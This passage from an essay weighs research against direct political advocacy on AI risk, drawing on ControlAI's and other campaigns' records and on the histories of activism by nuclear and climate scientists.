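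He is right that nobody could pass a serious bill without these companies noticing. But the amount of opposition varies, and SB 53 met much less of it than SB 1047 had. Advocates can reduce opposition by asking for less or negotiating earlier. Waiting could also increase it, since the industry's political funds have grown into the tens of millions of dollars.

Green-Lowe also replies that advocates learn only by doing. Someone who has never tried to win over a legislator won't learn how from a policy paper, just as a trainee children's doctor can't master the job by writing for medical journals. He recommends starting with less controversial policies, or with state and local politics, where there is less competition. This should appeal to cautious people too, because a clumsy meeting with a city councillor does far less damage than a clumsy national campaign. He admits that rude or ignorant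 advocates can do more harm than good, but thinks ordinary politeness is enough to prevent it. Politeness is probably enough in an office meeting, but that is less clear for a mass movement, whose leaders can't choose everyone who speaks for it.

Defenders of caution also underestimate the harm that research can do. One of Ngo's critics argued that too little safety research at a lab mainly helps the lab market itself as responsible. Governance research could serve officials in the same way if they cite it as a reason to do nothing yet. If AI is advancing as fast as METR thinks, the time spent on a long study may also be worth more than its findings.

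Research can even do harm when lawmakers adopt its proposals. Leicht warned that a popular movement would cling to an outdated demand, but careful specialists suggested the threshold that California is now stuck with.

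## What direct advocacy has achieved

If campaigning achieves little, researchers who avoid it aren't depriving the world of much. Alfour has said he wants campaigns to win a series of public political acts, each harder and more important than the last, which is a fair standard for any campaign. Meetings and signatures are fairly easy to get, a debate or a bill is harder, and a law is much harder still. Making a lab do something it wouldn't have done anyway is perhaps the hardest.

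### Meetings and signatures

ControlAI began approaching British lawmakers in December 2024, with no contacts in Parliament and about three people working on it. By February 2026 it reported that it had briefed more than 150 lawmakers and that 112 supported its campaign. Supporters sign a short statement that describes superintelligence as a threat to national and global security and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems.

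A critic who commented on Alfour's post counted only 35 members of the 650-seat House of Commons among the 112. The others were peers or members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. He picked five of the MPs at random and searched for what they had said about AI. Only one, Ben Lake, seemed to have spoken about superintelligence. The critic also noted that 33 MPs had just signed a motion about the dangers of chatbots, so getting 35 to sign something critical of AI may not be difficult. He guessed that no MP counted an AI takeover among their top five concerns.

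Alfour answered that he had only been trying to show that the experts who had warned him off the subject were wrong, not to measure ControlAI's impact. The signatures show that the experts were wrong, but not that ControlAI achieves more than the model testers and quieter policy groups he had criticised.

*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza and a co-author, is the fullest attempt at a comparison. The two belong to a group that works with ControlAI, and they let ControlAI comment on a draft. They report that ControlAI had 125 supporters by 5 May 2026, including 93 at Westminster, about half of whom were in the Commons. They compared this with eight other British campaigns and concluded that ControlAI was among the fastest and cheapest.

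It looks less unusual if one counts only MPs. The table does this for ControlAI and three of the other campaigns, all of which wanted MPs to back a new law or a referendum.

| Campaign | MPs who signed | Time taken | MPs per year | Staff working on Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | About 46 | 16 months | 35 | About 3 |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature bill) | 192 | 5.5 years | 35 | 1–2 |
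| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | 87 | 1 year | 87 | 3–5 |
| The Big Ask (climate law) | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 | 10–20 |

ControlAI recruited MPs at the same rate as Zero Hour and more slowly than the other two campaigns. It was faster than Zero Hour only if peers and members of the devolved legislatures are counted. But all three of those campaigns were on subjects that every MP already knew, whereas only one sitting legislator anywhere in the world had signed a statement about extinction from AI when ControlAI started. The Big Ask also asked for less, since MPs only had to add their names to a parliamentary motion. ControlAI has done well for a small group with an unfamiliar message, but the Big Ask had about nine times as many MPs by the time its law passed.

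Backbenchers also have much less power than ministers, who decide what the government will propose. Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, according to lgonza, ministers held at least 530 meetings about AI with the industry and its allies, and about one with ControlAI.

ControlAI has tried the same method abroad. Andrea (2026) reports in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* that the organization had briefed 279 lawmakers across all countries by March, as well as more than 90 congressional offices in the United States. In Canada, where it had one employee, its work led to parliamentary hearings on superintelligence where its own staff, MIRI and others testified.

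### Debates and bills in Parliament

The critic had overlooked two debates in the House of Lords in January 2026. When a reply pointed them out, he apologised, but he wasn't impressed, because the Lords has little power and debates five to ten subjects every working day.

In the first, Lord Fairfax cited a warning from the head of MI5 and asked how the government would keep advanced AI under control (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In reply, a minister pointed to the tests run by the government's AI Security Institute and up to £15 million for research on keeping AI controllable (Parallel Parliament, *AI Systems*, 2026).

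Three weeks later Lord Hunt opened a debate on an international moratorium by thanking ControlAI for its support. The campaign had put the question on the agenda, but the speeches, also on Parallel Parliament, show that the speakers disagreed about the answer. Lord Strasburger and the Bishop of Hereford wanted a moratorium. Baroness Neville-Jones thought one highly desirable but impossible in the short term, because President Trump would not cooperate. Lord Tarassenko, who had talked to colleagues at the AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, thought a moratorium would be unenforceable. He wanted ministers to consider giving the Security Institute a legal right to test models. Lord Hunt's evidence included the Security Institute's warning about "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control", so the campaigners relied on researchers too.

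ControlAI then moved on to legislation. In March Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, proposed an amendment to a cyber security bill that would let a minister shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. ControlAI helped to draft it and 11 MPs co-sponsored it. In its November summary of the bill, the government mentioned tougher rules, faster reporting of attacks and bigger fines, but no power to shut anything down.

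In September Sobel introduced a bill to ban the development and use of superintelligence. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that ControlAI drafted the bill and that bills from individual MPs very rarely become law. More than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in support. They included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, according to Stan (2026) in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach.

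Ben Lake MP secured a debate for 19 November, which was to be the first in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI (Davies, 2026, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*). He planned to call for binding rules and for Britain to lead international talks. The critic had searched Lake's Facebook page and found no sign of a strong interest in AI. The critic's guess that no MP cared much about the subject was reasonable in February, but Lake and Sobel have since put real work into it.

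### The prime minister's warning

The government also changed its tone. In July, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister was still telling the Lords that the best way to regulate AI was sector by sector. On 30 November Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and that humans must always keep control of it. He set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs, and promised to seek an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

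The 70 lawmakers had asked Burnham in September to use the G20 presidency in this way, so campaigners can cite a request that he met. But the lawmakers had wanted a treaty to stop superintelligence. His proposed guardrails are much looser: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should report risks and incidents, independent experts should check their work, and AI should serve the public.

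*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) attributes the Prime Minister's alarm to conversations with the AI Security Institute and the heads of AI labs, and doesn't mention campaigners. The institute had written to him that present safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). He had also just dealt with an apparently AI-assisted cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions.

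Politicians seldom give lobbyists credit, so the lobbyists' absence from the announcement proves little. A prime minister may find it easier to raise an alarming subject when dozens of lawmakers from several parties have already raised it. Still, the institute probably mattered more, because it had direct access to Burnham and evidence about the newest models. It is the sort of quiet institution that Muehlhauser credits with most of the field's progress. In February Alfour had criticised it for leaving extinction out of a report.

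### The Center for AI Policy and Congress

The Center for AI Policy did direct advocacy in Washington for almost two years before it closed. Green-Lowe reported that by May 2025 the center, with an average staff of about six, had held 406 meetings with congressional offices. It had also published a complete model bill in April 2024, when senators who wanted AI regulation had produced only frameworks of a page or two.

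The Center's best results were edits to other people's bills. Three congressional offices accepted changes that would, for example, have strengthened a safety office or protected its officials' financial independence. Outsiders can't check this, because Green-Lowe wouldn't break a confidence by naming the offices. None of the three bills passed, which he blamed on an unusually unproductive Congress. The Center was also the only organisation listed as endorsing a bill to help sellers of synthetic DNA check who their customers are. That bill would have cost just $5 million, so the lack of other endorsements supports his complaint that the field had neglected even easy lobbying.

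Green-Lowe had the opposite experience from Alfour when he asked for a ban. He said that talk of banning or pausing superintelligence research got "blank stares and a rapid end to the meeting", while proposals for compulsory audits got him invited back. One likely reason is that the two groups were asking for different things. A British peer can sign a statement of concern with little risk, but a congressional aide considering a bill has to think about whether it could pass and who would attack it. Green-Lowe thought that a ban by the United States alone would need protests on the scale of those against the Vietnam War.

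A year and a half later, without any such protests, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on artificial superintelligence (ABC News, *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI*, 2026). Their bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence partly as AI that can match or exceed human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Some people would say models already on sale meet this definition, so it would need work before a court could use it.

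Soares and Yudkowsky had met Sanders seven months earlier, and ControlAI had briefed dozens of offices, so blunt warnings may well have contributed to the bill. They have certainly made it possible to propose a ban in Congress. Green-Lowe, however, doubted whether a ban could pass, and the bill has not yet passed.

### The 99 to 1 vote

In July 2025, opponents defeated a proposed federal ban on state AI laws. The House of Representatives had passed a ten-year ban as part of Trump's budget bill, and Senator Ted Cruz championed a version in the Senate. If the ban had become law, California could hardly have enforced SB 53.

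The victory was harder than the margin suggests. Days before the vote, Senator Marsha Blackburn had agreed with Cruz on a five-year ban with exceptions. She then abandoned the deal, saying that it could still let technology companies exploit children and artists. After that, the ban was doomed, and even Cruz voted to remove it.

Many groups that campaigned against the ban could claim some credit for its defeat, including PauseAI US, Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation, 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors, child safety groups and Steve Bannon. Leicht gives most of the credit to right-wing populists, and Blackburn's stated reasons for opposing the ban support this view, since they had nothing to do with extinction. AI safety groups probably helped by spotting the provision early and organising opposition, but nobody has shown that the ban would have survived without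 them.

The victory wasn't final. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

### Votes on data centres

Worries about extinction played even less of a part in the largest popular victories over the AI industry. On 3 November 2026 Americans in 10 states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centres, and sided against data centres in nearly all of them. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) reports this count from CNBC. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) says the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents talked about electricity bills, water and air pollution.

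Pause advocates can take some encouragement from this, because ordinary voters beat some of the world's richest companies without waiting for experts to agree. But a company that loses one site can look for another, so the votes are more likely to raise the cost of AI than to stop anyone from building it.

An alliance with these voters would also be awkward. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, says the two groups can't agree on the facts about some subjects, such as data centres' use of water. He told Transformer, for *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, that an alliance would be "overwhelmed by passionate people" who understand the problem poorly. Cathy Rogers, who studies social movements, replied in the same article that technical people underestimate what the public can understand.

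### Pressure on the labs

Campaigners have had the least success in changing what labs do. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, but no lab agreed to stop. One signatory, Elon Musk, announced his own AI company four months later. In October 2025 the institute organised a second statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public strongly supported it. Over 100,000 people have signed, but the labs have continued their work.

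The May 2023 statement on extinction risk, which Alfour shows to lawmakers, has been more useful. It is one sentence long and committed the lab heads who signed it to nothing specific, and they didn't slow down. But almost three years later, Alfour could still use it to warn of extinction without asking anyone to take his word for it.

PauseAI's British branch has grown quickly. A year before its organiser wrote *One year of PauseAI UK*, its largest protest had drawn fewer than 50 people. It has since held two conferences, arranged another in the European Parliament and helped to organise what it calls the largest AI protest in the world. It got 63 British politicians to sign an open letter that accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul summit promise when it released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model before publishing a proper account of the model's safety tests.

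This was a sensible demand, because anyone could check whether Google had met it. Google published a safety report when it released Gemini 3 in November 2025. The letter may have helped, but new European rules on such documents had taken effect in August, and Google had already promised to follow the EU's code of practice, so the report doesn't necessarily mean that Google gave way to the protesters.

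In September 2025, Michaël Trazzi went on hunger strike for a week outside Google DeepMind's London office. He had been to a PauseAI protest and found it too small and brief to pressure anyone. He wanted Demis Hassabis, who led the company, to say publicly that it would stop releasing frontier models if the other big labs did the same. In January, Hassabis said at Davos that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries joined in, a remark Lord Hunt quoted in the Lords debate. That is close to what Trazzi had asked for, though nobody knows whether the hunger strike influenced Hassabis. The remark also committed Hassabis to very little, since he would only have to act if all his rivals did.

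### Research on lobbying and protest

In most of these cases, nobody knows what would have happened without the campaign. Political scientists have sometimes avoided this problem by choosing at random which politicians to lobby. In *Call Your Legislator* (2015), Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole describe an experiment in which constituents phoned randomly chosen Michigan legislators about a bill against school bullying. The calls made a legislator about 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill.

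Professional lobbyists have done worse in such tests. Matthew Camp, Michael Schwam-Baird and Adam Zelizer ran four experiments in two state legislatures and found no clear effect (*The Limits of Lobbying*, 2024). All these experiments concern state politics, and a bill against bullying, unlike AI regulation, isn't opposed by a trillion-dollar industry. A small effect in state legislatures doesn't rule out a larger one in the House of Lords, where many members had never heard of superintelligence.

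Judging by ControlAI's own figures, meetings with lawmakers seem to work better than mass emails. About half the British lawmakers it met went on to sign. Its British subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails, which lgonza estimates produced five to ten signatures. But lawmakers who agree to a meeting are probably more sympathetic to begin with. ControlAI could measure the effect of its briefings by listing lawmakers in a new country, approaching a randomly chosen half first, and comparing what the two halves say and do about AI over the next six months.

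Researchers can't assign protests at random, but they can compare otherwise similar places where the weather differed. In *Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013), Andreas Madestam and colleagues did this for the Tea Party rallies that conservatives held across the United States on 15 April 2009. More people protested where it didn't rain, and Republicans did better there in the following year's elections. Each extra protester added roughly 7 to 14 Republican votes, and members of Congress from those places also voted more conservatively.

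Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) examines protests by Black Americans between 1960 and 1972. Counties near non-violent protests moved towards the Democrats by about 1.6 to 2.5 per cent in presidential elections. Violent protests in 1968 moved white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9 per cent.

So protests can change elections and, through them, policy. But both movements were enormous, and a political party stood to gain from each. The Tea Party drew hundreds of thousands of people on a single day, while AI protests have mostly drawn dozens or hundreds. Holly Elmore has said that people who understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". These studies don't show that a protest of 100 people has a hundredth of the effect of one of 10,000, and it may have less, because a small crowd may get no press coverage.

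Lobbying can be worthwhile even when it has a low chance of success. Karam Kang, in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (2016), estimated that energy companies' lobbying had a very small effect on whether a policy passed. But the policies were worth so much to the companies that their lobbying still returned over 130 per cent on average. By the same reasoning, lobbying for a law that would reduce the risk of extinction could be an excellent investment even if it usually failed.

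Direct advocacy can also take a long time. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner and colleagues, followed 98 issues in Washington and found that policy on about 60 per cent of them hadn't changed at all after four years. When policy did change, it often changed a great deal. Blocking a new policy is usually easier than passing one, which helped opponents of the ban on state AI laws and will hurt supporters of a pause. The Big Ask had pop stars, more than 100 allied organisations and a subject everyone understood, and it still took three and a half years to get its law.

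## When nuclear and climate scientists turned to activism

Nuclear physicists and climate scientists have spent decades campaigning about the dangers they study, so their experience can show long-term results that campaigns about AI are too recent to show. They faced the same two worries, that officials would ignore quiet advice and that open campaigning would ruin an expert's reputation.

### Private advice in 1945

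Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist, helped start the American atomic bomb project. He wrote the 1939 letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that urged the United States to build a bomb before Germany did. By the spring of 1945 Germany was nearly beaten, and Szilard wanted to stop his government from using the bomb on Japan. He took a memorandum to James Byrnes, who was about to become secretary of state. Byrnes refused to pass it on to President Truman, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016).

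Szilard's colleagues at the project's Chicago laboratory then wrote a report under the physicist James Franck, finishing it on 11 June. They warned that other countries might have nuclear weapons within ten years, and that America's crowded cities would make it especially vulnerable. They wanted the government to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place first, which they thought would make it easier to agree on international control. In the preamble, reproduced in FAS's *The "Franck Report"* (1945), they wrote that they did "not presume to speak authoritatively" on national and international policy.

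Franck took the report to Washington the next day. An aide to Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, falsely told him that Stimson was away, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017). Stimson may never have seen the report. Stimson's advisory committee had already decided on 1 June that the bomb should be dropped on Japan without warning. The committee's scientific advisers, who included Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". Neither group seriously considered the proposals for international control, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005).

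Szilard's last attempt was a petition to Truman. In a cover letter to colleagues at other sites (*Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*), he pointed out that people condemned ordinary Germans for failing to protest against Nazi crimes, and said that the bomb's makers would have less excuse for silence. His early draft opposed any use of the bomb. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), was milder, and asked Truman at least to publish the surrender terms and give Japan a chance to accept them. In Chicago, 69 people signed it with him. Many also signed at Oak Ridge, until the military stopped the petition there as a security risk. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer talked Edward Teller out of circulating it, saying that scientists had "no business to meddle in political pressure of that kind". General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, insisted that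 the petition go through official channels, then held it until August. Neither Stimson nor Truman saw it before the bombing of Hiroshima.

Groves looked for evidence of wrongdoing that he could use to punish Szilard, but found none. Szilard was famous and came through fairly well, but the junior signers had less protection. Most of them didn't work on weapons after the war, some because they couldn't get security clearance and others because they no longer wanted to.

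The Franck Report is the classic example of private advice failing, but it isn't a fair test of private advice in general, because Stimson's committee had made its decision ten days before Franck's group finished writing. Officials had been more willing to listen to Szilard in 1939, when he was proposing a weapon.

### Public campaigns after Hiroshima

Once the bomb was no longer secret, the scientists could talk about it. Franck's committee became the core of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, founded in September 1945. In October two of its leaders wrote in *Life* magazine that scientists had a moral duty to warn the public and policymakers.

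The War Department backed a bill that would have given military officers a large role in controlling atomic research and set long prison sentences for breaches of secrecy. Scientists from the wartime laboratories opposed it. They formed a federation, briefed members of Congress in Washington and talked to reporters. The bill stalled, and in August 1946 Truman signed a law that put atomic energy under a civilian commission.

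Historians generally credit the scientists with stopping the War Department's bill. They had unusual advantages, since they had just built the most powerful weapon in history and hardly anyone in Congress understood it. But the new law kept strict secrecy, and the commission went on making bombs. The scientists' larger aim, international control, failed when the United States and the Soviet Union couldn't agree on terms.

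Some of them later suffered for their politics. Edward Condon, who had advised the senators drafting the law, faced years of loyalty investigations. The Nuclear Museum suggests that Szilard's petition contributed to the military's distrust of scientists, which helped lead to such investigations. Scientists who gave their advice privately were also at risk. Oppenheimer lost his security clearance in 1954, partly because he had confidentially advised the government against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb.

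The chemist Linus Pauling ran the best-known petition of the following decade. Nuclear tests in the open air were spreading radioactive fallout around the world, and in 1957 he began asking scientists to call for an international agreement to stop them. In January 1958 he gave the United Nations the petition, with more than 9,000 signatures. Later that year, scientists and volunteers in St Louis began collecting children's milk teeth. Their research gave the campaign evidence that parents could easily understand, by showing that strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests, was building up in the teeth.

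Pauling gave up the chairmanship of his division at the California Institute of Technology in 1958, under pressure from trustees. Two years later a Senate subcommittee ordered him to name the people who had helped him collect signatures. He refused, at the risk of prison, but the senators dropped the matter. In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests except those underground. On the day the treaty took effect, the Nobel committee announced that Pauling had won the Peace Prize.

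The historian Lawrence Wittner gives protesters around the world much of the credit for the treaty. Other causes mattered too, especially both governments' fright over the Cuban missile crisis. The treaty left out underground tests because the two sides couldn't agree on inspections, and each superpower carried out more tests after signing it than before. The public had worried mainly about health, and the treaty addressed that worry while the arms race continued. Leicht fears something similar for AI. But the treaty did greatly reduce fallout, which was an achievement in itself.

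### Quiet diplomacy and a quick law

Joseph Rotblat, a physicist, left the Manhattan Project in late 1944 after learning that Germany had given up trying to build a bomb. In 1957 he helped bring 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War to the Canadian village of Pugwash, and the Pugwash conferences have continued since. The participants spoke as individuals and in private, so they could try out ideas that their governments hadn't approved.

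Western officials at first suspected that the conferences served Soviet propaganda, and the Soviet participants couldn't criticise their government freely. But the political scientist Matthew Evangelista credits Pugwash and similar contacts with helping to persuade Soviet leaders that missile defences would make the arms race worse. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit such defences in 1972. Because the talks were private, it is hard to know how much they changed what governments did. Rotblat and the conferences shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

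The fastest success came in 1991, as the Soviet Union was collapsing with more than 27,000 nuclear weapons on its territory. Muehlhauser opened his 2020 account of AI grantmaking with this case. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a task force on the danger, and Ash Carter and other Harvard researchers wrote a report for the task force on what might happen to the weapons. Shortly before they published it, Carnegie's president arranged for them to present it to Senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and Richard Lugar, a Republican.

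Nunn later said that the report had an "astounding effect", and that he and Lugar built a consensus in the Senate within three or four weeks. Carter stayed after the briefing to draft the law with the senators' staff. The Nunn–Lugar Act passed before the end of the year and provided hundreds of millions of dollars to help former Soviet states secure and dismantle their weapons. By 2013 the programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads and 926 intercontinental missiles. Carter's part in it did not hurt his career, and he eventually became secretary of defense.

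The report probably deserves only part of the credit, because the senators' staff were already working on a similar plan. It helped senators who wanted to act persuade colleagues who were reluctant to send money to a former enemy. Carter also briefed senators and drafted a bill, which Dickens and Green-Lowe would call advocacy. He needed only a few weeks because he had already studied the subject. Muehlhauser uses the case to show that governing a technology can greatly reduce a catastrophic risk, but he warns against drawing too close a parallel between unguarded warheads and AI.

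### Climate scientists and the limits of neutrality

Climate scientists began with stricter rules about neutrality. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which governments set up in 1988 to assess the research, aims to inform policy without prescribing it. Its reports can estimate how much warming would follow from a given cut in emissions, but they don't tell governments which cut to choose. Governments approve the summaries line by line, which makes it hard for them to disown the findings later but gives oil-exporting countries a say in the wording. The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, likewise summarises evidence without recommending policies.

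Individual scientists had more freedom and had to decide how to use it. In a 1989 interview, Stephen Schneider, a climatologist who often spoke to the press, said that science required him to include every doubt and qualification, whereas winning public support called for frightening scenarios and simple statements. He said each scientist had to find a balance between being effective and being honest, and added, "I hope that means being both." Critics of climate science repeatedly quoted the passage without that last sentence and presented it as an admission that scientists exaggerate. Schneider's solution was to use short comparisons that conveyed both the urgency and the uncertainty, and to publish the full details elsewhere.

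In October 1983, the astronomer Carl Sagan wrote in a popular magazine that smoke from a nuclear war could freeze the planet, almost two months before he and his co-authors published their scientific paper. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider and a colleague ran a more detailed model and reported in 1986 that the cooling would be much milder. Sagan's haste annoyed many scientists, hurt his standing among them, and made it easier for supporters of nuclear weapons to attack him. But it's not clear that going public early hurt his cause, since some newer models have again predicted severe cooling and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev later said that such research had influenced him.

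James Hansen of NASA went furthest into activism. In June 1988 he told a Senate committee that he was 99 per cent confident the world was getting warmer, and newspapers worldwide reported it. As emissions kept rising, he turned to protest. Police arrested him in 2009 at a demonstration against coal mining in West Virginia, and several more times outside the White House. He kept his government job through these arrests, then retired in 2013 to campaign and support lawsuits against the government. His testimony made climate change a national issue in the United States. The effect of his arrests is much harder to isolate, because thousands of other people protested with him.

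### The proposal to stop climate research

In December 2021, Glavovic, Smith and White proposed in *The tragedy of climate change science* that climate scientists stop doing much of their research. Their argument is the closest parallel to the charge against AI strategy research. They wrote that society pays for science on the understanding that governments will use it for the public good, and that governments had broken this contract. Carbon dioxide emissions had risen by 67 per cent since the IPCC's first report in 1990, even though governments agreed that the science was settled. They concluded that more research was "diverting attention away from where the problem truly lies", which was in politics.

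Glavovic and his co-authors considered three responses. Scientists could carry on as before, which had failed for decades. They could do more social science and advocacy, but they had already tried this, and there was no sign that it would work in time. The third option was to halt research that merely documents global warming, along with further IPCC assessments, until governments acted. Glavovic and his co-authors called this unpalatable but thought it the only option with a real prospect of success. They compared climate policy with the early response to Covid-19, when some governments took drastic measures based on very incomplete science, and argued that a lack of knowledge couldn't be what was holding back climate policy.

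Other scientists mostly disagreed. Grist's *Nobody is listening to climate scientists. What if they went on strike?* (2022) points out that a strike works by withholding something powerful people need, and governments that ignore climate reports would hardly miss them. Kim Cobb, an IPCC author, doubted that "a vacuum of knowledge" would succeed where plenty of knowledge had failed. Andrew Dessler denied that any contract had been broken, arguing that society pays scientists to produce results and they do. Others said that people in poorer countries, where the research has large gaps, still needed to know how climate change would affect them.

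In *Don't gloss over social science!* (2022), Cologna and the historian of science Naomi Oreskes agreed that natural scientists had done their job and that powerful interests were blocking action. But they objected that the field needed more research, of a different kind, to expose those interests and find ways around them.

Glavovic has since narrowed the proposal. In *A new season for climate change science and praxis?* (2024), he describes the response as polarised, ranging from "open hostility to strong support". He says he and his co-authors deliberately left it to other scientists to work out how a moratorium would operate. He never wanted all climate research to stop, and he values work with local communities that helps them to act. He followed his own proposal by deciding not to take part in the next IPCC assessment, but few of his colleagues seemed ready to join him, according to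 the journalist Raymond Zhong. The IPCC began its next round of assessments in 2023.

The rise in emissions is also weaker evidence of failure than it looks, because it doesn't show what would have happened without the research. The IPCC estimated in 2022 that climate policies were already preventing several billion tonnes of emissions a year. But Glavovic's distinction between kinds of research is useful. Another paper arguing that AI might be dangerous is like another paper showing that the world is warming. Green-Lowe couldn't find an estimate of what it would cost to monitor large collections of chips, and producing one would be more like the practical work Glavovic wants to continue.

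### How many climate scientists campaign

Climate scientists can also show whether experts alarmed by a danger usually act on it. In *Climate change engagement of scientists*, Dablander and colleagues (2024) surveyed 9,220 researchers from 115 countries and every academic field. The table combines their results with the willingness figures from *How scientists can contribute to the social movements essential to protecting climate*.

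| Activity | Already done it | Willing to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Advocacy | 29% | 58% |
| Legal protest | 23% | 47% |
| Civil disobedience | 10% | 45% |

These figures are almost certainly too high for scientists as a whole. The researchers invited more than 250,000 academics, fewer than 4 per cent of whom replied, and activists were probably keener than others to take part, as the team acknowledges in *Scientists and climate change* (2024). If nobody who ignored the invitation had ever campaigned, the true figures would be about 1 per cent for advocacy and 0.4 per cent for civil disobedience, so the real numbers must lie between these and the survey's. As a rough check on the lower end, the group Scientist Rebellion estimated that about 1,000 scientists in 25 countries joined its protests during one week in April 2022, as Scientific American reported.

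In the survey, scientists who were unwilling to campaign tended to doubt that it would work, did not identify with activists, or feared for their credibility. Those who were willing but hadn't started mostly lacked time, skills or opportunities, or didn't know of a group to join. Critics of AI researchers might call these reasons excuses, and a survey can't rule that out. But if the answers are honest, introducing researchers to campaigners and giving them paid time to campaign would achieve more than accusing them of cowardice.

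Studying climate change doesn't seem to replace campaigning about it. *Climate Actions by Climate and Non-Climate Researchers* (2024), which uses the same survey, reports that climate researchers did considerably more advocacy and activism than researchers in other fields. This counts against the idea that research usually satisfies the urge to act. It doesn't prove that research leads to action, because people who care about the climate are more likely to choose to study it.

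### What advocacy does to a scientist's credibility

Many scientists avoid campaigning because they think it would make the public trust them less. Researchers have tested this by describing scientists to Americans and asking how much they trust those scientists.

In the best-known experiment, published in 2017, John Kotcher and colleagues showed more than 1,200 people a Facebook post by an invented climate expert. The post had six versions, ranging from a plain report of carbon dioxide levels to a call for a particular policy, according to Eos' *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests*. Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017), in *Controversy matters*, gave 2,453 people a newspaper article about flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. Some versions only described the danger, and others called for a mild or a controversial law.

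Two later teams tested how people respond to protest. Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025), in *Out of the labs and into the streets*, had 2,856 people read a news report about a demonstration against offshore drilling. Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists’ activism*, asked people to rate two scientists, one of them an activist. The first time, the activist went to rallies; the second time, police had arrested the activist for blocking trains.

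| Experiment | What the scientist did | Compared with | Effect on trust in the scientist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kotcher and colleagues | Called for climate action | Reporting findings | Fell only for a call to build nuclear power plants |
| Beall and colleagues | Called for a new law | Describing the danger | Fell only for compulsory flu jabs; sometimes rose |
| Dablander and colleagues | Joined the protest | Endorsing it | No clear change |
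| Thürmer and colleagues, first study | Attended rallies | Giving public talks | Seemed slightly less competent |
| Thürmer and colleagues, second study | Got arrested | Teaching and research | Trust in findings fell from 8.2 to 6.7 out of 10 |

The last three results conflict less than they seem to. Nobody in Dablander's experiment read about a scientist who had stayed out of the dispute, so it can't show how much taking sides harms a scientist's credibility. People in Thürmer's experiments judged an activist and a non-activist one after the other, which probably made the difference between them more obvious than it would be in ordinary life. Trust in the arrested scientist was still well above the middle of the scale. Trust in the scientist's whole field also fell, from 5.5 to 5.1 out of 7, which gives some support to moderates who worry that what radicals do will hurt them too.

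Protest also did little to persuade people. In Dablander's experiment, a scientist's presence at the demonstration didn't reduce support for drilling or increase donations to climate groups. In Thürmer's second study, people who read about the arrested scientist were slightly less inclined to take action themselves. But the effect of one short text is a poor guide to the effect of a real campaign, which may work by organising people who already agree.

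These experiments give some reassurance to AI researchers who call for action in general, but less to those who call for a pause. The two policies that reduced trust in 2017, nuclear power and compulsory vaccination, were both specific and divisive, as a pause is. The effects may also differ between political parties. Thürmer and colleagues cite a survey taken around the 2017 March for Science, which found that liberals thought better of scientists after the march and conservatives thought worse of them.

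The experiments also measured the opinions of ordinary people, whereas a policy researcher may depend on the trust of a few officials and colleagues. *Advocacy*, a study based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, describes two worries about credibility: that advocacy will reduce public trust in science, and that other scientists will doubt the advocate's objectivity. None of the experiments tested how other scientists would react.

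An employer's reaction can matter even more. Rose Abramoff, a climate scientist who took part in the 2022 protests in Washington, unfurled a banner at a scientific conference that December. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where the military had stopped Szilard's petition in 1945, employed her and fired her the next month.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

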